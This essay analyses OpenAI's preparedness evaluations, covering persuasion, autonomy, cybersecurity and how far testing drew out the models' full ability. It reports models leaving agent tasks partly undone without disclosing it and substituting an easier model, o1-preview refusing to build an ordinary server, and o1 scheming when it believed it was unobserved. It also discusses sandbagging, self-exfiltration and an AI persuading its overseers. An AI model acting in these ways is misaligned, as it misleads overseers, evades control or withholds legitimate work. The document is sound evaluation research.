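It is much less clear that the tests understated the danger to society. The 2026 participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which is more attention than most people give a political message. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

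Most of these studies also concern public policy and use participants in the US or UK, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out. We know less about other countries, or about attempts to deceive people for money. The researchers usually measured how much a model swayed people without recording how often it used manipulative tactics, so the results don't distinguish good arguments from dishonest ones.

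### Is persuasion a catastrophic risk?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. In the 2023 framework, the Critical level for persuasion describes a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model could be used to control nation-states or extract secrets.

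Much less ability than that might still be dangerous, because a government or company could use AI to hold millions of conversations at once, cheaply and without recruiting people who agree with its aims. The companies that build the models could also gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI with harmful goals might persuade the people responsible for checking it, which wouldn't require influencing a whole country.

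The main argument against is that persuasive ability doesn't provide an audience, and the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a conversation changes the votes of 2% of the people who have it. A campaign that reaches 5% of voters would gain 0.1% of the vote, which matters only in an extremely close election. Reaching half of voters would gain ten times as much, but other campaigns would be competing for their attention, perhaps with equally good AI.

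When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it said that tracked risks must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that their harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its bar for severe harm was similar to the 2023 definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which ones persuasion failed.

Political persuasion most plausibly fails the last condition, because opinions usually change slowly and opponents have time to reply. Elections can be an exception, since voters may not be able to reverse the result for years. It's harder to argue that the risk isn't new, because OpenAI counts an existing harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost, and low cost was its original reason for concern about persuasion.

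The criteria justify dropping mass persuasion better than they justify dropping the manipulation of a few important people. An attacker who wants a model's weights may need to deceive only one employee, so a small average effect across thousands of survey participants is little reassurance. The 2025 framework covers some of this danger in other categories, with social engineering mentioned under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. Both are research categories, which OpenAI scrutinizes less than its tracked categories.

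## Agent tasks behind the autonomy and cybersecurity ratings

OpenAI tested autonomy and cybersecurity by giving its models tasks to do on a computer and counting how many they completed. The model has to act, notice what went wrong and try again, so these tests are closer than a written exam to the behaviour people fear. But the scores depend heavily on the software around the model, so the first Medium rating for autonomy is hard to interpret.

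### What the autonomy tests stood for

OpenAI's model autonomy category covered an AI's ability to copy itself elsewhere and adapt, and to do AI research. OpenAI worried that people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. It also considered autonomy a prerequisite for the dangers of a model removing its own weights from its developer's control, improving itself, and acquiring resources such as money or computing power.

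OpenAI tested simpler tasks that a model would probably have to master first. The September 2024 card for o1-preview covered three kinds of task, and by January 2025 OpenAI was using five for o3-mini.

| Test | What the model does | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interviews | Answers 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from OpenAI's hiring process | Basic machine-learning skill |
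| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported problems in real open-source software | Software engineering |
| Agentic tasks | Sets up servers, runs other AI models and obtains computing power | Acquiring resources and copying itself |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past machine-learning competitions | Self-improvement |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduces code changes that OpenAI's employees made | Doing an OpenAI research engineer's job |

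Even before o3-mini, the interview questions left little room to measure further improvement. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, GPT-4o solved 95% of the coding problems when it had 100 attempts at each. Allowing 100 attempts is less generous than it sounds, because the problems come with checks that a correct answer must pass, so a candidate can discard wrong answers before submitting. o3-mini solved 92% on a single attempt. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored about 60%, the safety-trained o1-preview scored about 77%, and o3-mini matched o1.

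OpenAI pointed out that an interview problem takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. That is a fair objection to treating these results as evidence that a model can do the job and should be rated High. It also means that the interviews could have ruled out danger only in a model that failed them, and none of these models did.

### Setting up servers and buying computing power

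Of the tests in the cards, the agentic tasks come closest to testing self-copying. In September, OpenAI gave the model three main tasks: writing a server that passed requests to an OpenAI model and checked that users were authorised, getting a particular open-weight model running on a machine, and renting a powerful graphics processor from a cloud provider. It also set eight smaller tasks, which were simplified versions or single steps of the main ones.

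GPT-4o had scored 0% on the full tasks across 100 trials, though it often managed individual steps, such as logging into a remote machine. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 independent trials only about 5% of the time, so GPT-4o's true rate was probably below 3%. OpenAI chose tasks that a model should be able to do before it becomes dangerous, so failing them this consistently is good evidence that GPT-4o did not pose the danger, a clearer inference than most of the biology tests allowed.

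The o1 models and o3-mini did better on the smaller tasks, but OpenAI didn't credit any of them with completing a full task. Its automatic grader sometimes passed an attempt, but people who reviewed these attempts found that the model had left major parts undone without disclosing it. In several cases, the model had run an easier AI model instead of the one OpenAI had specified.

The safety-trained o1-preview often refused to build the server, which lowered its scores on some of the smaller tasks. OpenAI limited this effect in its September chart by showing the better-scoring version of each o1 model, with or without safety training.

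o3-mini did not stand out here. It had the highest success rate on several of the smaller tasks, but o1-preview, which OpenAI had rated Low, still had the best overall score in January. If the agentic tasks had decided the rating, o3-mini would have had no better claim to Medium than its predecessor.

### From 19% to 61% on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI instead attributed the Medium rating mainly to SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must fix the code. Tests that the model hasn't seen then check the fix. OpenAI had engineers check the original SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair, of which 477 worked on its own systems.

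The scores below are for a single attempt. Agentless is a publicly available scaffold that asks the model for a fix without letting it use tools freely.

| Model version | Scaffold | Score | Autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August card | Best public scaffolds at the time | 19% | Low |
| GPT-4o, September card | Agentless | 33.2% | Low |
| o1-preview, near-final | Agentless | 28.4% | Low |
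| o1-preview, before mitigation | Agentless | 38.4% | Low |
| o1-preview, final | Agentless | 41.4% | Low |
| o1 | Agentless | 48% | Low |
| o3-mini, launch candidate | Agentless | 39% | Medium |
| o3-mini, non-final checkpoint | OpenAI's internal tools | 61% | Medium |

GPT-4o's score rose by 14 points in about five weeks. The newer scaffold is probably the main reason, though a different version of the model may have contributed, and the second figure covers all 500 tasks instead of 477. o1-preview's score rose by 13 points between the near-final checkpoint and the released one. OpenAI said this didn't change its classification.

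With the same public scaffold, Agentless, o3-mini scored nine points lower than o1. If we treat the scores as independent samples of 477 tasks, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader who saw only the Agentless results would have expected o1 to receive the higher rating.

OpenAI got the 61% with a scaffold it built for editing files and fixing errors over many steps. That is about 291 solved tasks, compared with about 186 for the 39%. OpenAI said the checkpoint differed only slightly from the launch candidate, so the scaffold accounts for most of the roughly 105 extra tasks, unless that slight difference had a large effect.

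In its launch announcement for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) called the internal scaffold "maximum capability elicitation" and referred readers to the system card for both scores. But two OpenAI charts give different scores. The description of the announcement's chart gives o3-mini 48.9% at its highest reasoning setting, and a later chart comparing it with the open-weight gpt-oss models gives 49.3%. Either would put o3-mini about level with o1.

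### Did the model change or the scaffold?

OpenAI didn't publish a score for o1 with the internal tools, which we need to interpret o3-mini's 61%. If o1 had scored 50% with them, the 61% would reflect a better model, or at least one better at using tools. If o1 had scored 65%, it should presumably have been rated Medium in December, and the new rating in January would mostly reflect an improvement in OpenAI's testing.

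Some evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI noted in September that it hadn't trained o1-preview and o1-mini to run code or edit files with tools, and that it used Agentless to compensate. o3-mini was the first small OpenAI reasoning model that developers could connect to outside functions. Tool use is an ability of the model, even though it only shows with a suitable scaffold. Agentless may also have understated o3-mini's ability. OpenAI's scoring notes imply that failures to produce a usable fix noticeably affected the Agentless results but had little effect on runs with the internal tools.

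The framework bases ratings on the worst known case, which was 61%, so the launch candidate's 39% doesn't make the Medium rating a mistake. It would have been wrong to rate o3-mini on the weaker result because someone outside OpenAI could build a similar scaffold.

o1's Low rating is harder to defend. SWE-bench Verified uses real projects, which are usually harder to work in than the small or artificial codebases in the definition of Medium, and o1 fixed almost half of the faults with a simple public scaffold. The framework doesn't give a required success rate, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that half wasn't enough. But if it used a single cut-off on this benchmark, the cut-off was somewhere above 48% and no higher than 61%, and OpenAI never published it.

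OpenAI's internal scaffold may also be more than the "basic" one that the definition allows. On a strict reading, o1's 48% is better evidence for Medium than o3-mini's 61%, because o1 needed less help. Most likely, both models could do what the definition describes, and OpenAI only recognised this in January. If so, o1 already qualified for Medium on autonomy, although o3-mini was the first model to receive that rating.

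OpenAI also cited improved performance on "longer-horizon and agentic tasks" to justify the rating, but its own results only partly support this. o3-mini led on the interview coding problems and, with the internal tools, on SWE-bench Verified. But it scored below o1-preview on the agentic tasks as a whole and on MLE-bench, and it came last at reproducing OpenAI's code changes.

When OpenAI rated deep research Medium for autonomy in February 2025, it again cited SWE-bench Verified, in almost the same words. Deep research could browse the web, and OpenAI warned in the same card that tasks taken from open-source projects might have solutions online. This is a particular problem for SWE-bench Verified, because each project's maintainers had already published a fix for the fault.

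### Why OpenAI did not choose High

A High autonomy rating requires open-ended work. The framework's example was a code change that uses OpenAI's internal tools and documentation to train a new model on very varied data, so that it gets better at editing code. Each task in SWE-bench Verified includes a description of the fault, so even a perfect score wouldn't meet this standard.

Two tests bear on OpenAI's conclusion that o3-mini lacked this ability.

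The test based on OpenAI's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, is the closer match. The model starts with a copy of an OpenAI codebase from before an employee's change, reads a description of what to do, and edits the files. It succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. This is easier than the work in the High definition because a person has already decided what to change. So a model that clearly failed for lack of skill would be very unlikely to deserve a High rating.

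o3-mini scored 0%, both with and without safety training, but perhaps not for lack of skill. OpenAI suspected that the model had been confused about how to call its tools. It kept trying to use one that didn't exist in the test, even after repeated examples and corrections, and the conversations became so long that this probably hurt its performance further.

The 0% is therefore weak evidence of whether o3-mini could do the research engineering. The model followed instructions too poorly to work independently in the set-up OpenAI tested, but a developer might fix that by changing the format of the tools. An almost identical version of o3-mini had scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold that suited it. The model needed a similarly suitable scaffold on this test before the result could count as evidence against a High rating. How far OpenAI could have raised such scores is part of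 a wider dispute about elicitation.

MLE-bench gives more useful evidence. It uses competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. The agent receives the data, the instructions and a graphics processor, and normally has 24 hours. OpenAI counted the competitions in which the agent scored well enough for at least a bronze medal, which generally means beating most of the human entrants.

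With ten attempts at each of the 75 competitions, o1-preview won a medal in 37%, or about 28. o3-mini was more than ten percentage points behind, so it won medals in about 20 at most. The gap was smaller when the models had fewer attempts.

A Kaggle competition has a fixed goal and a score that entrants can use to track their progress. Research on how to build a better AI model often has neither, so a model that usually misses a medal probably can't do that research on its own. But many competent engineers would also miss a medal, and OpenAI didn't publish a human score under the same time limit or the result that would have suggested a High rating. The medal results are still reasonable evidence that o3-mini was below High, though the 0% score on pull requests makes the case look stronger than it was.

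There was less evidence for GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the model on a few machine-learning engineering tasks from METR and reported no successes in ten trials. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten.

When OpenAI published the policy in December 2023, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. One argument for that view is that a model rated Medium could still speed up a company's research by doing thousands of well-specified coding jobs very well while people make the open-ended decisions.

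### Hacking contests and the Low ratings for cybersecurity

OpenAI based its cybersecurity ratings on capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors search a deliberately vulnerable system for a hidden piece of text. It used challenges at high-school, college and professional levels, and counted a challenge as solved if any of the model's attempts succeeded.

| Model version | Attempts | High school | College | Professional | Rating |
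|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-mini | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | Low |
| o1-preview, near-final | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | Low |
| o1-preview, final | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | Low |
| o3-mini | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |

OpenAI did not use the high-school results in any risk rating. For those challenges, it had waived its usual requirement that a solution involve a non-trivial attack. In September, the models did better at professional level than at college level, partly because the professional set was much larger and more varied.

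GPT-4o's scores aren't fully comparable with the others because it had two fewer attempts and could use its tools for up to 30 rounds per attempt instead of 60. Some of the small improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview may come from the extra attempts.

o1-preview has three different professional-level scores. The near-final version scored 2.5% and the final version 7.3%, both in the September card. By December, when OpenAI published its card for o1, the figure for o1-preview was 16%. These numbers come from different checkpoints and revisions of the test, and the choice between them changes the story considerably. o3-mini's 21% is more than eight times the first figure but only about a third higher than the last.

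Repairs to the test could account for all of that last gap. In January, OpenAI said it had fixed a few faulty challenges, fewer than 10% of the set, including some that had failed to start properly. It included the repaired challenges in o3-mini's results but took the earlier models' scores from its previous cards. If o3-mini solved several challenges that hadn't worked for o1-preview, it could score five points higher without being any better at hacking.

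More seriously, the contests don't measure how much a model raises people's productivity, which is what defines Medium. In OpenAI's tests, the model worked alone, and nobody timed a professional with and without it. A model that solves only 7% of professional challenges by itself might still save an expert hours by writing routine code or explaining an unfamiliar program. The low scores in 2024 are therefore only weak support for a Low rating.

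The contests are better suited to ruling out High, since that level concerns what a model can do without human help. Contest challenges are designed to be solvable, and usually have no defenders trying to detect the intruder. A model that fails about four in five of the professional challenges, even with 12 attempts, is unlikely to carry out real attacks reliably on its own.

OpenAI rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity but seems to have thought it was getting closer to Medium. It listed monitoring and disrupting high-priority attackers among its new measures for the model, under a heading about increased risk.

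Deep research became the first model rated Medium less than four weeks later, but its web access made the contest scores harder to interpret. It could find a published solution and copy the answer, or come across part of a solution while looking for something else. OpenAI said that deep research stayed below its High threshold even with the attempts that browsing might have contaminated included. Contamination would normally raise a score, so this strengthens the conclusion that the model was below High. However, an inflated score might still have lifted a model from Low to Medium.

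Later models have received higher ratings. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI also rated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated as Critical, and OpenAI released it.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind its first Medium rating for autonomy. It announced the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended that other developers do the same.

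Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to add. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but the faulty ones make up at least 16% of the full set of 500.

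The second problem was contamination. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

In the 2025 rating, tests that reject correct fixes would have made o3-mini's score too low, while solutions in its training data would have made it too high. OpenAI checked much newer models for contamination, so we don't know whether o3-mini had seen any of the answers. Neither fault explains the 22-point gap between its two scaffolds, because both used the same tasks and nearly the same model.

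OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249.

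Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have tests that reject correct work, as in the older benchmark, but others have tests so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. The engineers found incomplete tests in 9.4% of the benchmark. These are less dangerous for a safety rating because they make a model look more capable than it is, while overly strict tests could leave a model rated below a threshold it had crossed. OpenAI acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

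By then, OpenAI's policy no longer included the Low and Medium levels, and o3-mini's SWE-bench Verified results had been the reason it was rated Medium rather than Low for model autonomy. The first system card under the 2025 framework, for o3 and o4-mini, replaced model autonomy with a narrower category called AI Self-improvement. OpenAI reported only that neither model reached High.

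## Whether the tests drew out the models' full ability

In the December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI said that it sought the "worst known case" through custom training, scaffolds and prompting, but it called the results a lower bound on what the model could do. A rating below High means that the model's full ability falls short of the High threshold, and a lower bound can't establish that by itself.

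### Why a lower bound is not enough

The best score anyone could get from a model on a test is at least as high as the best score testers got. If the testers' score reaches the level that would point to High, the best possible score does too, but if it falls short, the best possible score may or may not reach that level.

To conclude that the model is below High, testers also need to know that the elicitation gap, A − S, is smaller than the margin, T − S. If a model scores 40% and the threshold is 60%, for example, it is below the threshold only if better elicitation would add less than 20 points. Testers can't safely assume this, since OpenAI's two scaffolds for o3-mini gave scores 22 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

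OpenAI seldom published T, and it didn't estimate the gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), writing that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains how testers could justify treating their results as an upper limit on what people could get a model to do. The testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. If the testers have more skill, more labour and the same tools, misusers probably won't get more out of the model than the testers did. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would have more people than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and probably more skill per person.

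This reasoning works only while conditions stay the same. After a release, outsiders may publish better scaffolds or training methods, and no company can reproduce the work of the whole machine-learning community. Redwood therefore suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. A developer that keeps its model on its own secure servers can still respond if the new results are worse.

OpenAI's week-long exercise with biology experts could have helped set an upper limit on what a novice could get from o1-preview, since the experts probably got more out of it. But OpenAI published no score from the exercise.

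The argument is weaker for coding and hacking, where people who misuse a model may be skilled engineers with months to build a scaffold. OpenAI knew more than they did about the model's training, but it had much less time before launch.

### What METR found with a few days of access

METR, the nonprofit that tested several of OpenAI's models, has published guidance on elicitation (METR, 2024). It advises testers to use the best-performing version of a model and its scaffold, then look at why the remaining attempts failed. It calls a failure spurious if someone could easily fix it and it doesn't reflect a real limit on the model's ability, such as when an agent finds the right answer but submits it in the wrong format. It counts a failure as real if there is no obvious fix.

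According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR tested GPT-4o on 77 tasks from 30 groups of related tasks, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. METR chose tasks that a model would need to be able to do before it could copy itself or speed up AI research. It ran GPT-4o in a simple agent and compared the results with those of people working under various time limits. METR judged GPT-4o slightly less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

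METR had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini. A small amount of work on the scaffold substantially improved the models' performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

The same thing happened with o1. In METR's simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step. OpenAI reported in the December card that, with these changes, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, and about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt. The comparison was uneven because Claude still had the simple scaffold, but it shows that a modest change in software could reverse the two models' order.

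METR estimated that about 70% of o1's observed failures were probably spurious even after these changes. In some, the agent didn't use its tools correctly. METR might have been able to fix this if OpenAI had told it what format was used to train the model to call tools. METR also found some of o1's reasoning impressive. The model succeeded on a task that METR had never seen a public model complete, in which an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experimenting.

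For example, if an agent fails 60% of its tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, the spurious failures make up 42% of all tasks. Fixing them all would raise the agent's success rate from 40% to 82%, provided that nothing else then went wrong.

That is too optimistic, because a METR researcher said METR defined spurious failures broadly and that, with earlier models, a small amount of effort had fixed about half of them. Fixing half of the 42% would add 21 percentage points, raising the success rate to 61%. Some of the repaired attempts would also fail later for a real reason, and if a third did, the success rate would be 54%.

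| Assumption about the spurious failures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None fixed | 40% |
| Half fixed, and two-thirds of those attempts then succeed | 54% |
| Half fixed, and all of those attempts then succeed | 61% |
| All fixed, and all of those attempts then succeed | 82% |

The starting figure of 40% is invented, but most other starting figures would also give a wide range. METR's result was therefore good evidence that o1 could do at least as well as a person given two hours, but it did little to show that o1 couldn't do much better.

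Mowshowitz considered METR's test the most important part of the card. He worried that testers would systematically underestimate new models, and that a company might one day release a model that would reach High for autonomy or cybersecurity with modest adjustments nobody had tried before launch.

Evaluators still had to adapt scaffolds to particular models. METR later began to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. METR used a slightly modified scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

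### The US and UK government tests of o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, tested o1 before its release and shared their initial findings with OpenAI. OpenAI mentioned this work in its system card but left out the results, which the institutes published in a joint report.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had the same kind of trouble as METR. The early version of o1 they received had problems calling tools and formatting its output. They first tried the tests on a small development set, read the records of the model's actions, and changed prompts and software that seemed to be at fault. They then ran the full tests, fixed more of the remaining problems, and ran the tests again. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might still score higher.

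To test hacking, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests, and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 of its own, and had experts judge their difficulty.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, average of single attempts | 35% | 30% |
| US: Cybench, at least one success in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
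| UK: tasks for a technical non-expert, ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice, ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

o1 came out ahead on the US institute's test but behind on the easier UK tasks. Chance may explain part of the difference. With 40 challenges, the standard error of a 45% score is about eight points, so o1's ten-point lead on the US test is not decisive. The agents' software, or scaffold, also differed, and the two institutes cautioned that a scaffold may suit one model better than another.

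The US figures suggest that more attempts with the same agent would have added little. If o1 had a 35% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt, it would have solved almost all of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 45%, so it mostly succeeded on the same challenges repeatedly. The figures don't show how much a better agent would have helped.

The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time available. It had used only one agent design and hadn't tailored it to individual tasks. Its tests also included only two tasks at the level of a cybersecurity expert and none at the level of a state-backed team. This shortage of hard tasks would matter less for ruling out danger if o1 had reliably failed the easier ones, since it would then be unlikely to manage harder ones. But o1 completed nearly half of the apprentice-level tasks,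 and some of its failures on the rest may have come from the faults in tool use.

US AISI and UK AISI also spent much less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. A determined attacker could spend more, so the institutes noted that their results might understate what o1 could do with as much money as a human would be paid.

### Giving o1 biology software

The US institute's biology test is directly relevant to OpenAI's written evidence. It used five parts of LAB-Bench, including Cloning Scenarios, on which o1-preview had done worse than human experts in September. The experts had used specialised software, so the institute gave o1 a programming tool with standard biology packages to make the comparison fairer.

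The software helped a lot with questions about DNA and protein sequences, where o1 came close to expert performance. On Cloning Scenarios, it made little difference to single answers. But when the institute asked each question 20 times and took o1's most common answer, o1 with the software matched the experts.

In September, o1-preview had scored about 39% by a similar method, against the experts' 60%. Much of that gap had closed by December. We can't say how much of the change came from the software, the newer model or chance on so small a test. Still, it would soon have been wrong to treat the September score as a limit on what OpenAI's models could do.

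o1 remained below the experts on ProtocolQA, the multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory instructions. The institute gave it no software for those because it didn't expect the packages to help. It described its set-up as fairly basic and suggested that web search, access to scientific papers or tools made for particular tasks could raise scores further.

Strict marking can also hide ability. The institute turned some of the sequence questions into open questions, and the models usually did worse on them. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. An automatic grader marks these answers as completely wrong, although a user might find them close enough or correct them easily.

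US AISI and UK AISI did not assign a risk level based on these results. The US institute said that without better tests and studies of people in laboratories, it remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risk. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

### The o1 that OpenAI tested and the o1 it released

Some readers of the December card noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several preparedness tests. In the hacking contests, for example, o1 solved 13% of the college-level challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse.

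In an explanation that Mowshowitz reproduced, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well. Roon also said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", but didn't know why OpenAI hadn't made this clearer.

Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon replied that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant more to certify that models weren't dangerous than to showcase their abilities. This is a weak defence because using scores from a weaker version is worse in safety certification, where the company might miss a danger, than in advertising, where it would only undersell its product.

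Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had labelled results from a substantially weaker model as o1's, released them alongside o1, and used them to check whether o1 was safe to release. Mowshowitz also thought many of the test scores were too low to take seriously, even for an earlier checkpoint. On 11 December Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive answer two days later.

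On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the web version of the card, confirming that it had run the preparedness tests and the external red teaming on a near-final checkpoint. It had run its other safety tests, such as those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the version released on 5 December. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental post-training improvements in following formats and instructions, with no change to the base model. It had therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

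The new section shows that Mowshowitz was right that the preparedness tests used an older model, but wrong to assume that the refusal and jailbreak results also came from one. Mowshowitz had also guessed that METR tested the final o1, but METR had an earlier checkpoint too. OpenAI had partly disclosed this in the original card, which described the model in the preparedness tests as "near-final", in a sentence that was easy to miss, and warned that the released model's exact scores might vary.

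OpenAI's argument that the earlier results still applied is more convincing for written biology questions than for agent tasks. A model gets most of its knowledge of biology from its initial training, so a small improvement in following instructions probably wouldn't change its written answers much. The same improvement could matter more in agent tasks, because a model that calls a tool incorrectly can fail a task it otherwise understands.

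OpenAI's explanation of the hacking scores suggests that the tests may have understated the released o1's ability. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores largely to its following instructions less well than o1-preview. It then improved o1's instruction-following before the release, in a change that it called incremental.

o1-preview had recently gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified between its near-final checkpoint and its release. The same gain would have taken o1 from 48% to 61%, the score with which o3-mini was rated Medium for autonomy. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the released o1, so this is only an illustration, but the update could easily have mattered to a rating.

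Mowshowitz similarly thought that o1 could plausibly deserve a Medium rating in more categories but was unlikely to deserve a High in any. He was more concerned that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a later, more dangerous model as Medium.

OpenAI could have addressed this with little effort by rerunning a few of the agent tests on the released version. If the scores had barely changed, it would have had evidence, not just a judgement, that the old results applied. OpenAI added the explanation after launching an improved o1 on 17 December, and it stated that the card did not cover that model.

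### What OpenAI tested for o1 pro

OpenAI also offered o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power to think about hard questions. The card lists two checkpoints of o1 but none of o1 pro, and OpenAI published no preparedness results for it. Mowshowitz asked about o1 pro but got no answer.

The omission would be less serious if o1 pro were just o1 with more time to think. Some of OpenAI's tests already gave o1 extra computing power, for example by taking the most common of 32 answers or allowing 12 attempts at a hacking challenge. Those methods may provide some of the benefit of longer thinking, but a model that makes the same mistake in every short attempt might catch it if it thought for longer.

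### Training a model for the dangerous task

The strongest elicitation OpenAI promised was to fine-tune a model for the particular misuse it was testing for. Developers can fine-tune a model for safety tests with two different aims.

One aim in drawing out a model's full ability is to stop it from refusing, as OpenAI did with the research version of GPT-4o in its biology study. Such a version shows what information the model already has and gives when asked.

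The other aim is to make the model as good as possible at the dangerous task. For laboratory troubleshooting, a developer would train the model on many failed experiments and their solutions, then test it on new ones. The GPT-4o card doesn't describe a version trained for this purpose. OpenAI wrote that it had used custom training for o1 "where relevant", but it didn't identify the tests or report how much the training had helped.

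Steven Adler examined this promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). Adler had previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Adler's Lawfare author page. Adler praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, but found little public evidence that it was doing so. Adler argued that without such tests, companies were underestimating the risks of their models.

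One reader, Daniel, whose team helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled telling colleagues that the testing would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. They agreed that it would, and used weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, Daniel was surprised that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for developers, recommends giving models suitable tools and many attempts, reading the records of their work and fixing spurious failures. It lists further training on similar tasks only as a bonus. It also asks developers to give outside testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

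There is a reasonable case for that order of priorities. If a model fails because it can't call a tool, fixing the tool takes less work than training the model, and the result is easier to interpret. Redwood Research points out that training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. A high score after training might then show only that someone with the right data could create a dangerous model, not that the released model is dangerous.

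Which finding matters depends on the threat. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan an attack can't retrain the model, so testing a version that doesn't refuse, with good prompts and tools, gives a fair estimate of the help they might get. OpenAI's framework used the pre-mitigation rating to decide how well to protect the weights, and someone who steals the weights can train the model however they like, so the specially trained version is the right one to test for that decision.

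Fine-tuning also guards against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When Redwood's post appeared, its author thought that models couldn't yet sandbag in a targeted way, and that prompting a version without refusals would probably be enough. Apollo Research's tests of o1 give some reason for caution. In 37% of one set of scenarios designed to elicit scheming, o1 followed its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated, then pursued its own when it believed it had little oversight. Sandbagging on a test of ability would also require a model to distinguish tests from real use, though o1's behavior in these scenarios wasn't itself sandbagging.

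For the 2024 models, ordinary failures were probably a much larger problem than deliberate underperformance. METR and both government institutes found agents that couldn't use their tools properly, which they could explain without assuming that o1 was trying to look weak.

### How large the gaps can be

The size of an elicitation gap depends heavily on what the testers change. The gains for OpenAI's models ranged from 10 points with extra attempts on Cybench to about 22 with a different scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. These are absolute gains on different tests, so their average would mean little. But they suggest that on an agent task, scoring 10 points below a threshold is too close to be reassuring, and that even 20 points may not be enough if the testers have tried only one scaffold.

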